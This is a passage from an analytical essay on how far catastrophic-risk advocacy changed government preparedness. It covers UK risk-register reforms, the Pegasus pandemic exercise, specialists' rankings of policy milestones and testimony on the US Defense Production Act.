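| A longer horizon for the national risk assessment | Kept at five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for deliberate attacks, and still far short of what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted |
| More openness about risk | Kept, with a new edition of the National Risk Register in January 2025 |
| Separate treatment of chronic risks | Extended, with a separate public analysis of chronic risks in July 2025 |
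| Stronger oversight from outside the responsible departments | Still missing from the Action Plan, which left the Cabinet Office in the lead |

The three changes that survived all altered documents that officials already produced. Civil servants mostly keep their jobs when a British government falls, so a method they have adopted can outlast the ministers who approved it. This durability makes the changes more valuable than a promise that depended on one minister. But it also suggests that officials wanted the changes for their own reasons, which makes it more likely that they would have happened without the advocates.

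The proposal for independent oversight failed again, despite stronger backing than before. In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended a statutory body, independent of ministers, to advise on preparedness and assess it. Advocates had asked for something similar for years, and a public inquiry led by a former judge carries more weight than a think tank, but the Action Plan did not create the body.

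The government held a large national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than a new edition of a risk register, because departments had to act on their plans and could discover faults in them. Advocates of work on catastrophic risk can't easily claim much credit for the exercise, because the inquiry had also recommended regular exercises and most of the public remembered the last pandemic.

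An evaluator should sort the achievements in the government's 2026 implementation report in the same way. A new strategy or committee counts as a document or a meeting. Extra staff for local emergency planning, or a plan that officials rewrote because of what went wrong in Pegasus, would count as a change in preparedness. The evaluator would then need to find out who had asked for the change and whether the Treasury had paid for it with new money.

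### How advocates rank a law against a funded programme

Some advocates treat adoption as an early step. In interviews, nine specialists in catastrophic-risk policy discussed how to persuade governments to prepare for a disaster that cooled the climate and ruined harvests. They thought it could be fairly easy to get "a file in a drawer", a plan that officials write and put away, but that nobody could guarantee officials would use it when the disaster came. Getting the hazard into a law or national risk list was probably necessary for most government funding but meant little by itself. A government grant or contract would be a huge milestone, and they knew of none for this kind of disaster. In Argentina, which could feed many people abroad after such a disaster, civil servants had shown interest but offered no money.

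By that ranking, the US Act is worth having mainly because it could lead to something else. On its own, the annex would sit unused, so the law includes an exercise to make officials use it. The British register puts hazards on a national list.

All nine specialists had some interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, so other officials and campaigners might rank the steps differently. The specialists also did not think governments had to take the steps in order. For example, a government could fund research on resilient crops without ever passing a law about them.

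Plans that were filed away can still help in a crisis. Officials then have little time to think, and even a poor plan may list the people they need to call. The people who wrote it may also remember one another. These benefits fade as staff leave, and they depend on the plan being roughly right.

Jared Brown, cofounder and executive director of Global Shield, testified to the Senate about the Defense Production Act (Brown, 2025, *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*). The act lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers and pay for extra production. Brown said that agencies often plan to use these powers in a crisis and hope that industry can respond, although a legal order cannot make a factory produce what it has no capacity to make.

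Brown also described a committee of agencies that Congress set up in 2009 to improve how the government prepares to use the Defense Production Act. He said that under several administrations the committee failed to produce the regular reports the law required, and its members gave no real leadership. He was asking Congress for further reforms, so he had a reason to stress the failure of the last ones. Still, an advocate has little to gain by pointing out that laws of the kind he promotes may go unenforced, and his claim about the missing reports is easy to check.

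The results that funders announce tend to stop at an earlier stage than these advocates' own rankings do. Founders Pledge reports a summit, a publication and a mandate for Global Shield, but it doesn't report that any agency rewrote a plan or spent money. Forecasts can also be vague about what counts as success. Of the seven people who answered a survey connected with the interviews, six gave a ten-person campaign at least a 10% chance of a policy breakthrough in the country they knew best, and three put it above 50%. These figures may be realistic if a breakthrough means a line in a risk register, but they look high if it means a funded programme to feed a population through years of failed harvests, since no government had yet paid for even a grant.

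The specialists thought advocates could also be useful after adoption, because a small group that stays in place can keep attention on a subject when officials leave. That could matter a lot at an agency that has lost more than a sixth of its staff. The claim is also easier to test than most. An evaluator could ask the officials now responsible for the annex how they first heard of it, and whether anyone outside government had asked them when it would be ready.
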